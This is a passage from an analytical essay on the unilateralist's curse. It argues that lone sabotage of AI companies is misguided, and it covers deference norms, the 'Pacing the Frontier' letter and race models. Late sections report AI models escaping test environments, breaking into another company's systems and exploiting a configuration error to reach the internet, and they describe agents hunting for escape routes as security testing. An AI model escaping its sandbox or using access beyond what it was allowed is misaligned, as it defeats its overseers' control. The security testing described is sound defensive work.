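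Even people who give reasons may not have thought them through. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay suspected that an attacker who expects to gain time by removing an executive is relying more on association than on reasoning about cause and effect. Another suggested that an attacker might hope to deter executives or demonstrate a strong belief in the danger, but noted that the public could see the attack as a sign of insanity.

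### Distrusting one's own reasoning

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ends Don’t Justify Means (Among Humans)*, gave a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on how many other people could act. He suggested that humans may have evolved to believe they are acting for the good of others when their actions tend to benefit themselves. Revolutionaries, for example, sincerely believe they are better than the corrupt government they oppose, then become corrupt after taking power. They needn't have planned this, because they may have inherited the tendencies of ancestors who did the same and left more descendants.

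If human brains work this way, the feeling that a harmful act would be righteous is weak evidence that it would do good. Yudkowsky calls such brains "corrupted hardware" and proposes following rules against harmful acts even when breaking them seems beneficial. His rule forbids murder even when it would benefit the tribe. If it ruled out only murders that *seem* beneficial, people would reply that their own murder really would help.

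Philosophers often test such rules with an imaginary case in which killing one innocent person is certain to save five. Yudkowsky considers replying that a human being could never be that certain, but calls this a dodge, because life sometimes does force such choices. Every legal system, for instance, accepts some risk of jailing innocent people to jail guilty ones. He still thinks that consequences are what ultimately matter. In his view, humans shouldn't reason that the end justifies the means because the consequences are terrible when they do. A reader pointed out that philosophers such as Hare had already discussed this at length.

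The rule depends on which way people's judgment is biased. Yudkowsky wouldn't apply it to a mind without the human bias, and says that creatures who overestimated the harm they did to others would need the opposite rule. In the model, if people overrated a harmful act by one standard deviation, an act worth −3 would look on average like −2. The chance that one person mistakenly carried it out would rise from 0.135% to 2.3%, and the chance that at least one person in a group of 100 did so would rise from 12.6% to 90%.

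It's less clear that this bias affects lone sabotage. Yudkowsky's main example is seizing power, which benefits the person who does it, whereas an attacker is likely to go to prison. Some people did call the accused man in San Francisco a hero, and a wish for admiration could distort someone's judgment in a similar way. But the evolutionary explanation is speculative, and Yudkowsky refers to historical evidence about where such reasoning leads but doesn't present any. The argument gives people a reason to be suspicious of their own conclusions when these favour violence, though they can't use it to work out how large their bias is.

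### Whether the argument can reach the people most likely to act

A calculation is unlikely to stop someone who is in acute psychosis or wants revenge. *Taking political violence seriously* describes a less extreme case. A friend of the author said that if he believed superhuman AI was possible, he would want to kill everyone working on it, and he insisted that it must be impossible. The author thought the friend was afraid. In the post, the author responds partly with arguments about what violence could achieve, and partly by telling him that his fear makes sense and that there is useful work for him to do.

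The argument could still influence people who care about consequences and are undecided, but persuading most of them may not help much. Suppose 1,000 naive people could carry out an act worth −3. If the argument permanently dissuaded a random half of them, the chance that somebody acted would fall only from 74% to 49%. If it convinced only people who already thought the act harmful, the chance wouldn't change.

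The argument may do more good with the people around a potential attacker. If most lone attackers tell family or friends what they intend, somebody often has a chance to argue with them or warn the police. A friend who understands the curse can take the danger of AI seriously and still explain why one person's confidence is a poor reason to attack. If the attacker won't listen, the friend can phone in a warning. *You can't trust violence* was written by someone who made that kind of call.

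## Rules for deferring to others

If one person's confidence is a poor reason for a drastic act, the people who could carry it out need another way to decide. Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity, under which anyone in a unilateralist situation who is trying to serve the common good should become less likely to act alone, or to block something alone, until the group can expect to act neither too often nor too rarely. The principle is meant to remove only the extra mistakes that arise because any one member can act for everyone, so the group will still make mistakes when its members misjudge things.

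### Three ways to follow the principle

Bostrom and colleagues imagine scientists who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV while developing a vaccine against it. Publishing the discovery might help people prepare defences or help somebody make a weapon. Most of the scientists think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

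Shared deliberation might have prevented this. If the scientists had pooled their evidence and reasoning, the one who favoured publication might have learned of an overlooked danger or persuaded the rest. But discussion takes time, and people who could carry out an act don't always know who else could. Sometimes the dispute is about whether to disclose something, and people can't discuss it widely without disclosing it. Well-informed people also often still disagree after hearing each other out.

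The scientist could instead have adjusted their belief by considering what it meant to be the only one in favour. This reasoning leads a careful person to require a higher estimate before acting, and many people find it hard.

The remaining option is moral deference, which Bostrom and colleagues sum up as "comply in action, defy in thought". The scientist still believes that publication would do good, and can keep arguing for it, but leaves the decision to the group. Committee members do the same when they lose a vote and carry out the decision anyway.

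Deference may suit someone who expects human extinction better than the other two methods do, because it doesn't require them to accept that the others are right, which they may never do. It also doesn't require a particular moral theory. Someone who judges rules by their consequences could treat deference as a moral principle, if everyone does better when everyone accepts it. Others could treat it as a practical guide to doing what their own theory recommends.

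### What a group gains by deferring

Even an arbitrary rule of deference helps. Bostrom and colleagues consider a rule under which only the tallest person able to carry out the initiative may decide whether to do so. Tall people have no better judgment than short ones, but the rule stops the most optimistic person from deciding for everybody. It offers no protection if the tallest person is biased, and hardly anyone would accept it.

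The table compares several rules for five people with independent, normally distributed errors. The last column shows the average effect on the common good per possible act, assuming that 90% of possible acts are worth −1 and 10% are worth +1, as in an earlier example.

| Rule | Act worth −1 happens | Act worth +1 doesn't happen | Average effect if 90% are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person acts on their own estimate | 57.8% | 0.01% | −0.42 |
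| One arbitrary member decides | 15.9% | 15.9% | −0.06 |
| Majority vote | 3.1% | 3.1% | +0.07 |
| The average of the five estimates decides | 1.3% | 1.3% | +0.09 |
| Nobody may act | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Moving from separate decisions to a single arbitrary decider removes most of the harmful acts, and a vote removes most of those that remain.

Averaging beats voting slightly in this model, but one person can distort it more easily. The five people who estimated an act's value at −30, −20, −10, 0 and +10 have an average of −10. If the last of them decides that the act might save humanity and raises the estimate to +1,000, the average jumps to +188. A vote still goes against the act, because a larger estimate doesn't give that person more votes. In the case of AI, someone who assigns an enormous value to preventing extinction could, under averaging, outweigh a very large number of people who think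 an attack would be mildly harmful.

### Obeying existing laws and customs

Bostrom and colleagues suggest three more practical norms. One is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if everyone doing so would remove the curse. They mention two studies from the early 2000s that some people thought could help someone develop biological weapons. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice about publishing them. No law required this, but if all the journals complied, an author could no longer get around a cautious editor by finding a less cautious one.

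Under this norm, a person considering sabotage would obey the laws against arson and assault. They can do so without finding the other people who could act or working out what those people think.

The law forbids all attacks, including any that would do good. In the table, a ban therefore does slightly worse than a majority vote, but much better than leaving five people to decide separately. It would remain better than separate decisions unless more than about 37% of possible attacks were beneficial, and the evidence on violent protest gives little support for a share that high.

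Bostrom and colleagues concede that obeying existing institutions may mean deferring to "biased procedures or agents". They also concede that where no international law applies, deferring to national laws recreates the problem among countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to allow it.

### Yudkowsky's argument for law

The gap between national laws is central to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, the essay Yudkowsky published after the firebombing in April 2026. He thinks a ban with gaps would achieve nothing, so he wants a worldwide treaty against developing AI much further. Governments would collect the expensive chips needed to train and run the largest systems into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision.

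Yudkowsky accepts that such a treaty depends on force. If a country such as North Korea built an unsupervised data centre and diplomacy failed, he thinks the signatories should be willing to destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even at the risk of nuclear retaliation, which he considers unlikely. But he wants governments to announce their intentions clearly enough beforehand that nobody ever has to carry them out. In his view, several wars began because one leader failed to predict when another would use force.

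He sees a moral difference between this and an attack by a private person, because people can learn what the law forbids and avoid its penalties. He extends this protection to Sam Altman, who would have to obey the treaty's ban like everyone else and should not have to fear any other violence.

This reasoning is about predictability and the curse is about errors of judgment, but both favour leaving the use of force to a public procedure. Under Yudkowsky's treaty, governments would agree in advance on what triggers an attack, so the most alarmed government couldn't decide alone. Not every government would have to agree, though, since a country that had refused to sign could still be attacked.

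His precedent is nuclear weapons. In the 1940s and 1950s, some people thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring them. Governments slowed their spread without one, and rival powers cooperated because neither side expected to do well in a nuclear war. One reader replied that this happened only after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, and wondered whether a treaty on AI would also need a catastrophe first. That is a serious reason to doubt that the treaty can come in time, but it doesn't show that a private attack would bring it closer.

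### When the state is lawless or captured

The reader who cited Parliament's war against Charles I accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilantism, but denied that states always punish predictably and private groups always act as vigilantes. Some governments stay in power by destroying the trust people need to organise independently, and their violence is unpredictable because they don't want anyone to hold them to account. Even ordinary governments make exceptions to their own rules, for example when prosecutors choose whom to charge.

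Another reader raised the possibility of capture, in which an industry gains control over the officials meant to regulate it. The reader argued that technology companies could use their immense lobbying resources to sabotage any effective law on AI. What should people do then?

Both objections weaken the claim that every state decision deserves deference. If AI companies had bought the legislature, the absence of a law against building dangerous AI would be very weak evidence about whether such a law was a good idea. But a saboteur breaks laws against arson or assault, which AI companies didn't write and which protect their critics as well. Someone can therefore believe that the government is hopelessly biased about AI and still have good reason to obey those laws.

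The case of Parliament also gives little support to a lone attacker. Parliament was a large body with its own rules, and its members had to persuade one another. If a government is so lawless that obeying it makes no sense, people still need a way to check their judgment, and they are more likely to find it in an organised opposition than in one person's private conclusions.

### Holding a vote

Bostrom and colleagues suggest creating a procedure where no suitable law or custom exists. In mid-1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference in February 1975, which produced broad agreement on guidelines for the research.

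The microbiologists reached a consensus, but the formal norm that Bostrom and colleagues propose involves a majority vote among those able to carry out the initiative. Under this norm, people in a unilateralist situation should promote such a vote, abide by the result and encourage the others to do the same.

Someone planning to sabotage an AI developer can't hold a vote among everyone able to do it. Nobody has a list of those people, and most of them wouldn't identify themselves. To vote sensibly, they would need to know roughly what the act was and whom it might hurt, and any of them could then warn the police. An honest vote would also put the idea to people who had never considered it, and some of them might go ahead even if the majority voted against it. Holding the vote could therefore increase the number of potential attackers.

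The microbiologists could confer openly because waiting a few months for a decision didn't spoil their research. An attack depends on secrecy, so a discussion wide enough to correct the attacker's errors would probably also prevent the attack. This is an advantage of open discussion for everyone except the attacker.

A would-be attacker might compromise by consulting a few trusted friends. Suppose an act is worth −1, and a person who favours it asks four others. The person will go ahead if at least two of them agree, which makes a majority of the five. If the four are chosen at random, the chance of this majority is 12%. It rises to 38% if all four come from the half of the population most favourable to the act, and to 86% if they all come from the most favourable quarter.

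Asking only sympathisers produces agreement but provides little check on the plan. Secrecy makes this hard to avoid, because sympathisers are the only people it feels safe to ask. Someone who consults random groups until one agrees has a similar problem. After five groups, the chance that at least one has had a majority in favour is nearly half. The person may sincerely feel that they have submitted the plan to other people's judgment, even though they have mostly selected the judgment they wanted.

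A vote also restrains only the people who accept its result. If four of the original five abide by the majority but the fifth acts on their own estimate, the chance of a harmful act rises from 3.1% to about 17%, which is slightly worse than letting one arbitrary member decide.

### Imagining a vote

A person can avoid the practical difficulties of a vote by imagining its result. The last norm Bostrom and colleagues suggest is that people in a unilateralist situation act only if they judge that a majority of those able to act would approve. This requires no communication, so even someone planning a crime could apply it.

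If everyone predicted the majority perfectly, the result would be the same as a real vote. Errors in prediction make the norm less effective. Read literally, the norm also requires people to carry out an act they think harmful if they expect the others to approve, which few people would do if the act were arson. So suppose that people act only if they favour the act and expect a majority to approve. If each supporter predicts the majority correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that one of five people carries out an act worth −1 is about 10%. If supporters predict it correctly only half the time, the chance is about 34%. If they always assume that the others secretly agree with them, they are naive agents again, and the chance is 57.8%.

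Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that people may overestimate how widely others share their views. They still expect the norm to do some good, provided the most optimistic people realise they are unusually optimistic.

An imagined vote on sabotage would very likely go against it. The groups that campaign hardest against AI development condemned the April attacks, and Yudkowsky, who is about as worried as anyone, begged people not to be violent. Some people may privately approve of sabotage but be afraid to say so. A would-be attacker has no way to count them, though, and one who assumes that many secretly agree is relying on private judgment again instead of the imagined vote.

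It is easy to ask these imaginary voters whether they want slower AI, when the question is whether they support the attack. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites figures showing that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and that four in five want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. An attacker would be wrong to take this as majority support, because the respondents favoured government rules and were not asked about attacking anyone. A person can want slower AI and still think arson would be wrong and counterproductive, as most campaigners evidently do.

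### Who should have a vote

Both real and imagined votes require deciding who counts. The simplest electorate is everyone able to carry out the initiative, and Bostrom and colleagues note that this group is often relatively easy to identify. People able to carry out sabotage are harder to identify, and limiting the vote to them leaves out anyone who decided against violence long ago and never acquired the means.

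Another possibility is to include everyone competent to judge the initiative, such as people who study public opinion, AI policy or political violence, most of whom will never be in a position to attack a company. This should improve the result, because they know more about the likely effects. But somebody has to decide who is competent, and a person who expects extinction may regard anyone who doesn't as incompetent for that reason, which would shrink the electorate to the sympathisers again.

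The widest group that could vote on an initiative is everyone it would affect. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three agents who could each carry out an initiative. Two of them approve of it, but it would also affect millions of other people, almost all of whom think it harmful. A vote among the three would let it go ahead, although this seems morally worse than asking everyone affected.

For an attack on an AI developer, this electorate would include the employees and guards the attack might injure and campaigners whose reputations it might damage. They would presumably vote against it. Some would be voting in their own interest, but a rule that excluded everyone with something to lose would also exclude the attacker's family and anyone who expects AI to kill them.

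Bostrom and colleagues also give a reason for excluding some people from the vote. Suppose four nations agree to abide by a vote on whether to cool the planet, while a fifth wants to vote but will go ahead whatever the result. It seems unfair to let the fifth influence the others' decisions when it won't be bound by the vote itself, and excluding it gives nations a reason to commit to the result. Bostrom and colleagues do not settle who should get to vote.

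The choice of electorate may not matter much for sabotage. Only people who already favour violence seem likely to approve it, and they are too similar to correct one another's errors. The choice matters more for decisions about AI itself, on which well-informed people disagree and the public has had little direct say.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

People who fear AI can also act together openly. On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short open letter to the United States government. An early version had 1,171 signatures, and by 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

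The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and several of its other co-founders; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports.

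The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They also wrote that AI might then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society may need a way to gain time, but every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

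The letter did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, said they wanted the ability to slow down later rather than a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Joshua Achiam of OpenAI signed without knowing what form the tools should take, and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberately controlling the pace would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

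This disagreement helps make the letter a good example of deference. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, observes that people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing that the time for one had come. They could keep their different opinions about AI and still ask for a procedure that might one day settle what to do. The microbiologists of 1974 went further by stopping the disputed research while they worked out the rules.

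John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps to establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. When worried employees stay silent, they can't tell how many colleagues share the worry. Now that more than a thousand have signed, everyone can see that many do, whereas a lone attacker has to guess what others think.

As with a march or petition, someone who overrates a letter's value can add only their own name, and the government can still refuse the request.

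The letter was still not a vote, because nobody counted the employees who read it and decided against signing, and the wider public had no part in it. Altman also said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Companies might favour rules that suit them, so the letter is better evidence of what its signatories fear than of which rules would be best for everyone.

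The list of names raises another problem for a potential saboteur, because an attack on one of these companies could injure some of the people who had just asked the government for a way to slow AI down.

AI company employees have used open letters for other causes. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed one urging their companies to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI use, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

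### What followed the letter

Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment. Altman said he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI development.

About a week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) offered tentative proposals for American regulation in *How to pace the US frontier*. They defined pacing as controlling when developers in a given place produce AI systems above a specified level of capability. Although the letter had asked for an international effort, they thought it might be better to start with domestic rules and extend them to other countries later. They had spent less than a week on the proposals and published them to start a discussion, so that others could find the mistakes before any of the proposals became law.

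In September, Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), taking its name from the letter. Anthropic would give outside evaluators access to its work similar to an employee's, and he called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. To limit the pace of development, companies in democratic countries would need to coordinate with government support, and then governments worldwide, including authoritarian ones, would need to coordinate with each other.

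It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused, because Amodei might have written much the same essay without it. His two reasons for wanting to slow down were the growing use of AI to build better AI and an incident that OpenAI had disclosed a week before the letter appeared. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into another company's systems.

By November the idea had many supporters but no agreed meaning, since it is easier to agree that there should be a procedure than to agree on one. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, described a "fragile consensus" and complained that nobody knew how to put it into effect.

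Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), was more specific about legislation. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his proposal would let regulators block the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Anthropic itself adopted a 14-day wait, which Häggström called wholly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

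Voluntary promises have had mixed results. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz praised Anthropic and OpenAI for admitting outside evaluators. But he reported that the companies weren't giving the evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. He also doubted that audits would achieve much unless somebody could act on the findings.

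*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new caucus on AI safety by the end of the year. Representative Lori Trahan was revising a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new ones with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author hadn't yet agreed to the changes.

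President Trump opposes both pacing and binding rules on AI. Overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which Wiblin thinks would be hard to get at current levels of concern. He expects narrower measures, such as protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report incidents to Congress, to have a better chance.

All this is slow, but a binding law still depends on persuading more legislators, including Republicans who have so far held back, and an attacker would need a reason to think that setting fire to a building makes them more likely to agree.

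## Whether AI developers are themselves acting unilaterally

A would-be saboteur can accept this account of the unilateralist's curse and apply it to the AI companies. Any one of several companies could build a system that endangers everybody, without asking the others or the public. The companies disagree about the danger, and the one that worries least will go first, so everyone else bears the consequences of its estimate. On this view the developers are the unilateralists, and a saboteur who stops one of them is only correcting its mistake.

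Much of this is true. Armstrong thought that large technology companies especially should allow for the curse, because they can give an innovation to a great many people at once, and governments are unlikely to ban a popular innovation even if it badly harms some of its users. He added that where regulators are corrupt or captured by industry, companies are themselves responsible for being cautious. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself. He thinks that a few unrestrained companies competing for customers and investment are likely to produce the worst outcomes.

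But the saboteur's argument also requires that saboteurs' mistakes do less harm than developers' mistakes, and that damaging one developer keeps the dangerous system from being built.

### How far developers fit the model

AI companies are fairly close to being in a unilateralist situation. Investors, chip suppliers and governments could stop a company, but its competitors and most of the people it puts at risk can't.

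The unilateralist's curse can apply to AI developers even though their work, unlike arson, is mostly legal. Governments disagree about the danger too, so one government's permission may just reflect another optimistic estimate. Legality still makes a practical difference, because courts, inspectors and legislators can reach a company that works openly, and may be able to correct its mistake if the danger develops slowly enough for them to notice.

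The model fits less well on motives, because Bostrom and colleagues assume that everybody is trying to serve the common good, whereas AI companies also want to make money. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has filed draft papers for a possible public share offering, and that xAI has raised $20 billion to speed up its work. Pooling everyone's honest estimates of the danger won't necessarily stop a company that goes ahead for profit, because it can accept the pooled estimate and still gain by continuing.

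The model also assumes that an initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. But a careless company might build a much more dangerous system than a careful one would. A company may therefore go ahead because it fears what a rival would build, even if it would prefer that nobody built anything.

Developers can't learn much from one another's choices either. In the basic model, when someone acts mistakenly, others have usually considered the act and refused. Several AI companies are going ahead at once, but the saboteur is right to give little weight to their apparent agreement that the work is safe, because people who thought the technology too dangerous mostly didn't found AI companies. Amodei recalls the "haunting question" of whether to work in the field at all, and others who asked it presumably decided not to.

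### Racing against rivals

Rivalry can push developers to take a risk even when none of them has misjudged it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every kind of intellectual work people do.

Two developers compete for a prize worth V, and deploying the system costs I. With probability π the system is safe, and in the simplest version the first developer to deploy it takes the whole prize. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each developer D. The leader can expect

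πV − (1 − π)D − I,

while the follower, who wins nothing but suffers the same catastrophe, can expect

−(1 − π)D.

A developer prefers leading to following when the first amount is larger. Both amounts include the same loss from the catastrophe, so it cancels out, and each developer deploys once V exceeds I/π, however large the catastrophe would be.

For example, if I is 1, π is 80% and D is 10, the threshold is 1.25. If the prize is worth 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2, so each hurries to be the leader. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which developers deploy despite an expected loss.

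Fear of catastrophe speeds up the race if each developer trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose that a developer thinks its own system would be safe with probability π₁ and its rival's with a lower probability π₂. Going first now seems to protect the world from the rival. Tan calls this extra benefit, D(π₁ − π₂), the "saviour premium", and it lowers the threshold to

[I − D(π₁ − π₂)]/π₁.

The table uses the same cost and an 80% chance of safety. In the third column, each developer estimates its rival's chance of safety at only 75%.

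| Cost of catastrophe to each developer | Prize at which rivals deploy | Prize at which they deploy if each thinks itself safer | Prize at which a developer with no rival deploys | Prize at which deploying benefits the two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 2.50 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0.63 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
| 20 | 1.25 | 0 | 6.25 | 11.25 |

In the bottom row, a developer would deploy for no prize, just to keep its rival from deploying first. Both developers can reason this way, though at most one of them can be safer than the other.

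Tan believes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their work in roughly these terms. Amodei denies that his strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he concedes that a company can improve the industry's practices more easily when it is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

Tan describes the lower threshold as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different. The curse comes from random errors in people's estimates, and sharing those estimates reduces it. In the basic version of Tan's race, developers could agree on every number and still race. Under the curse, people are also less likely to mistakenly carry out a more harmful act, provided their errors stay the same size, whereas in Tan's race a worse catastrophe either makes no difference or makes developers hurry more. The two problems can occur together,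 since a developer may overestimate its own safety.

The saboteur assumed that the least worried developer would go first. If Tan is right, it could be the most worried one.

The result depends on the assumption that if one developer waits, the other will deploy. In the example with a prize worth 2, both would get zero if neither deployed, which is better than losing 1.4. A developer that could rely on its rival to wait would therefore wait too. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of going first. Tan replies that they modelled the choice before a race begins, and that this race has already begun.

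Tan doubts that voluntary agreements to pause will work, and proposes changing what developers stand to gain and lose. In the example with D equal to 10, guaranteeing the follower 40% of the prize would raise the threshold from 1.25 to 6.25, the point at which deployment benefits the two developers together. A penalty of 20 on the leader alone if its system proved unsafe would raise the threshold by the same amount. The leader would have to deposit the money in advance, because nobody could collect it after human extinction. Tan admits that no company could afford twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still help.

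Under Tan's scheme, a developer would get its deposit back if it deployed a system that independent inspectors had certified as safe. A saboteur might claim to be imposing a penalty of this kind, but a company can't protect itself from arson by passing an inspection.

### A second group that can make mistakes

Even if developers were naive agents exactly as the model defines them, the people who might attack them would be in a second unilateralist situation, with their own errors of judgment.

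One might hope that the two groups' mistakes would cancel out. We can favor the saboteurs by assuming that an attack always stops a project and does no other harm. In this model, developers carry out a project if at least one of them thinks it is good, and saboteurs stop it if at least one of them thinks it is harmful. Everyone's errors are independent and follow the same bell curve as before.

| Who decides | Project worth −1 goes ahead | Project worth +1 goes ahead | Average effect if half are harmful | Average effect if 90% are harmful |
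|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five developers, each acting alone | 57.8% | over 99.9% | +0.21 | −0.42 |
| The same, with five saboteurs | under 0.01% | 42.2% | +0.21 | +0.04 |
| The same, with 100 saboteurs | almost never | almost never | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote of the five developers | 3.1% | 96.9% | +0.47 | +0.07 |

If half of the projects are harmful, five saboteurs don't improve the average outcome. They prevent nearly all the harmful projects, but they also stop good projects, and the benefit lost exactly equals the harm prevented. With 100 saboteurs, hardly any projects go ahead, harmful or good.

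If 90% of projects are harmful, as someone who fears AI may well believe, the saboteurs improve matters, though a vote would do slightly better. So the saboteur's reply could succeed in principle, but only if most AI projects are harmful and attacks stop them reliably and with few drawbacks.

The calculation also treats judging a project and judging an attack on it as the same task, but someone who correctly believes that a company is building something terrible can still be mistaken in thinking that setting fire to its offices will help.

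### Why damaging one developer is not a veto

In the spoiler case, a single refusal settles the matter, but an attack on one AI company leaves the others free to continue.

If a saboteur permanently removed one of the five naive developers at random, the chance that any developer carried out a project worth −1 would fall only from 57.8% to 49.9%. Removing the most optimistic developer would reduce it to 18%, but the saboteur would have to identify that developer and stop it permanently.

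The other four may also change their behaviour, since they could hire the damaged company's staff and take its customers. If the chance that each of them goes ahead rose from 15.9% to 19.4%, the chance that at least one does would be back to 57.8%.

Tan gives a reason why it might rise. A developer that knows its rival is far behind has time to work on safety, and an attack that shortens its lead reduces that time. A saboteur could instead attack a careless company that is behind, but Tan warns that this might push the company to deploy an unsafe system early because it is desperate not to lose the race.

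The company will also try to recover. Bostrom and colleagues mention that when people can undo each other's actions, they may end up in a "costly tug-o-war". If a saboteur damages a building, the company can repair it and hire guards. The next attack must get past the guards to do the same damage, so it is more likely to injure someone. Both sides can continue like this without settling whether anyone builds the dangerous system, though the saboteur will probably be arrested before a large company runs out of money for repairs.

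### Planning to shut down every rival

Stopping all the other projects at once would come closer to a real veto. Some people have suggested that the first company to build safe AGI should use it to stop the others by force, which they call a "pivotal act". Critch (2022), in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, reports meeting at least a dozen people who were serious about this, and argues that companies shouldn't plan for it.

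Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if one group built it safely and the world let every other project continue, another group would probably build an unsafe version. But he denies that the first group must therefore attack the rest. Before it had AGI, the group would probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it could demonstrate to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. These outsiders could then help bring in regulation.

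He also expects the plan to do harm long before anyone carries it out. Other organisations would distrust a company that intended to attack its competitors, and new employees who doubted the plan would make colleagues suspicious of one another. If the company acquired the necessary power, it would be under pressure to act before anyone could stop it. Rivals who learned of the plan, perhaps from former employees, would fear for their property and physical safety and take more risks to win the race.

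Critch thinks humanity should be able to forcibly disable the hardware of an AI system that is out of control, but that AI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to build or use that capability.

One reader replied that "'Humanity should do X' is not a plan". The reader argued that people who favour a pivotal act aren't making a logical mistake. They expect most institutions to remain unconcerned about AI, so telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations is no use. The reader agreed that advocating aggressive unilateral action has bad effects, and thought that urging it on companies one can't influence might be worst of all.

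Another reader asked why anyone would need to shut down the other projects, since a safe and powerful AI might instead help people defend themselves, deter attacks and reach agreements. But the reader conceded that a cautious project might spend so long on safety that a less careful one overtook it.

A third described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which a group with less of one needs more of the other. A lone saboteur has very little of either, because damaging one company doesn't stop the remaining projects, and the saboteur has no institution that could persuade or compel the others to stop.

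The disagreement is largely about whether institutions will ever act. In 2022 people mostly had to guess, but by the end of 2026 there was some evidence.

### The pauses of 2026 and the call for pacing

OpenAI paused parts of its work twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused training of its most advanced systems and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. In September OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

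Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this second pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its restricted research systems, and the agents found previously unknown weaknesses that let them reach the live internet. The company fixed these and restarted training on 1 October. It also barred internet access during frontier training, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

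Anthropic's 14-day wait is a smaller restriction of the same kind, because it delays only the use of a new model to develop its successors.

Tan's paper predicts that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", won't slow the race unless it changes what developers stand to gain or lose. OpenAI's pauses count somewhat against this, since a company did stop after a frightening incident. But an 11-day pause probably reduces a company's lead only slightly. OpenAI also decided on its own when to stop and restart, and its competitors had no obligation to do the same.

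Competitors may not know when a pause has ended. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) appeared on 24 October, more than three weeks after the restart. A developer deciding whether it is safe to wait needs more current information about what its rivals are doing.

Amodei's September proposal was meant to address this. Anthropic could commit on its own only to the first step, which was to admit outside evaluators. Amodei considers this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, and he compares the evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also warns that some of the cooperation needed for the later steps is legally difficult without government support.

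Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their systems safe and outsiders confirm that they have, not that companies stop training. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. Because laws take time, he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

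Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release new capabilities. If he is right, withholding capabilities would protect the public from some misuse, but it wouldn't prevent accidents inside the companies or stop them from using unreleased models to build more powerful ones.

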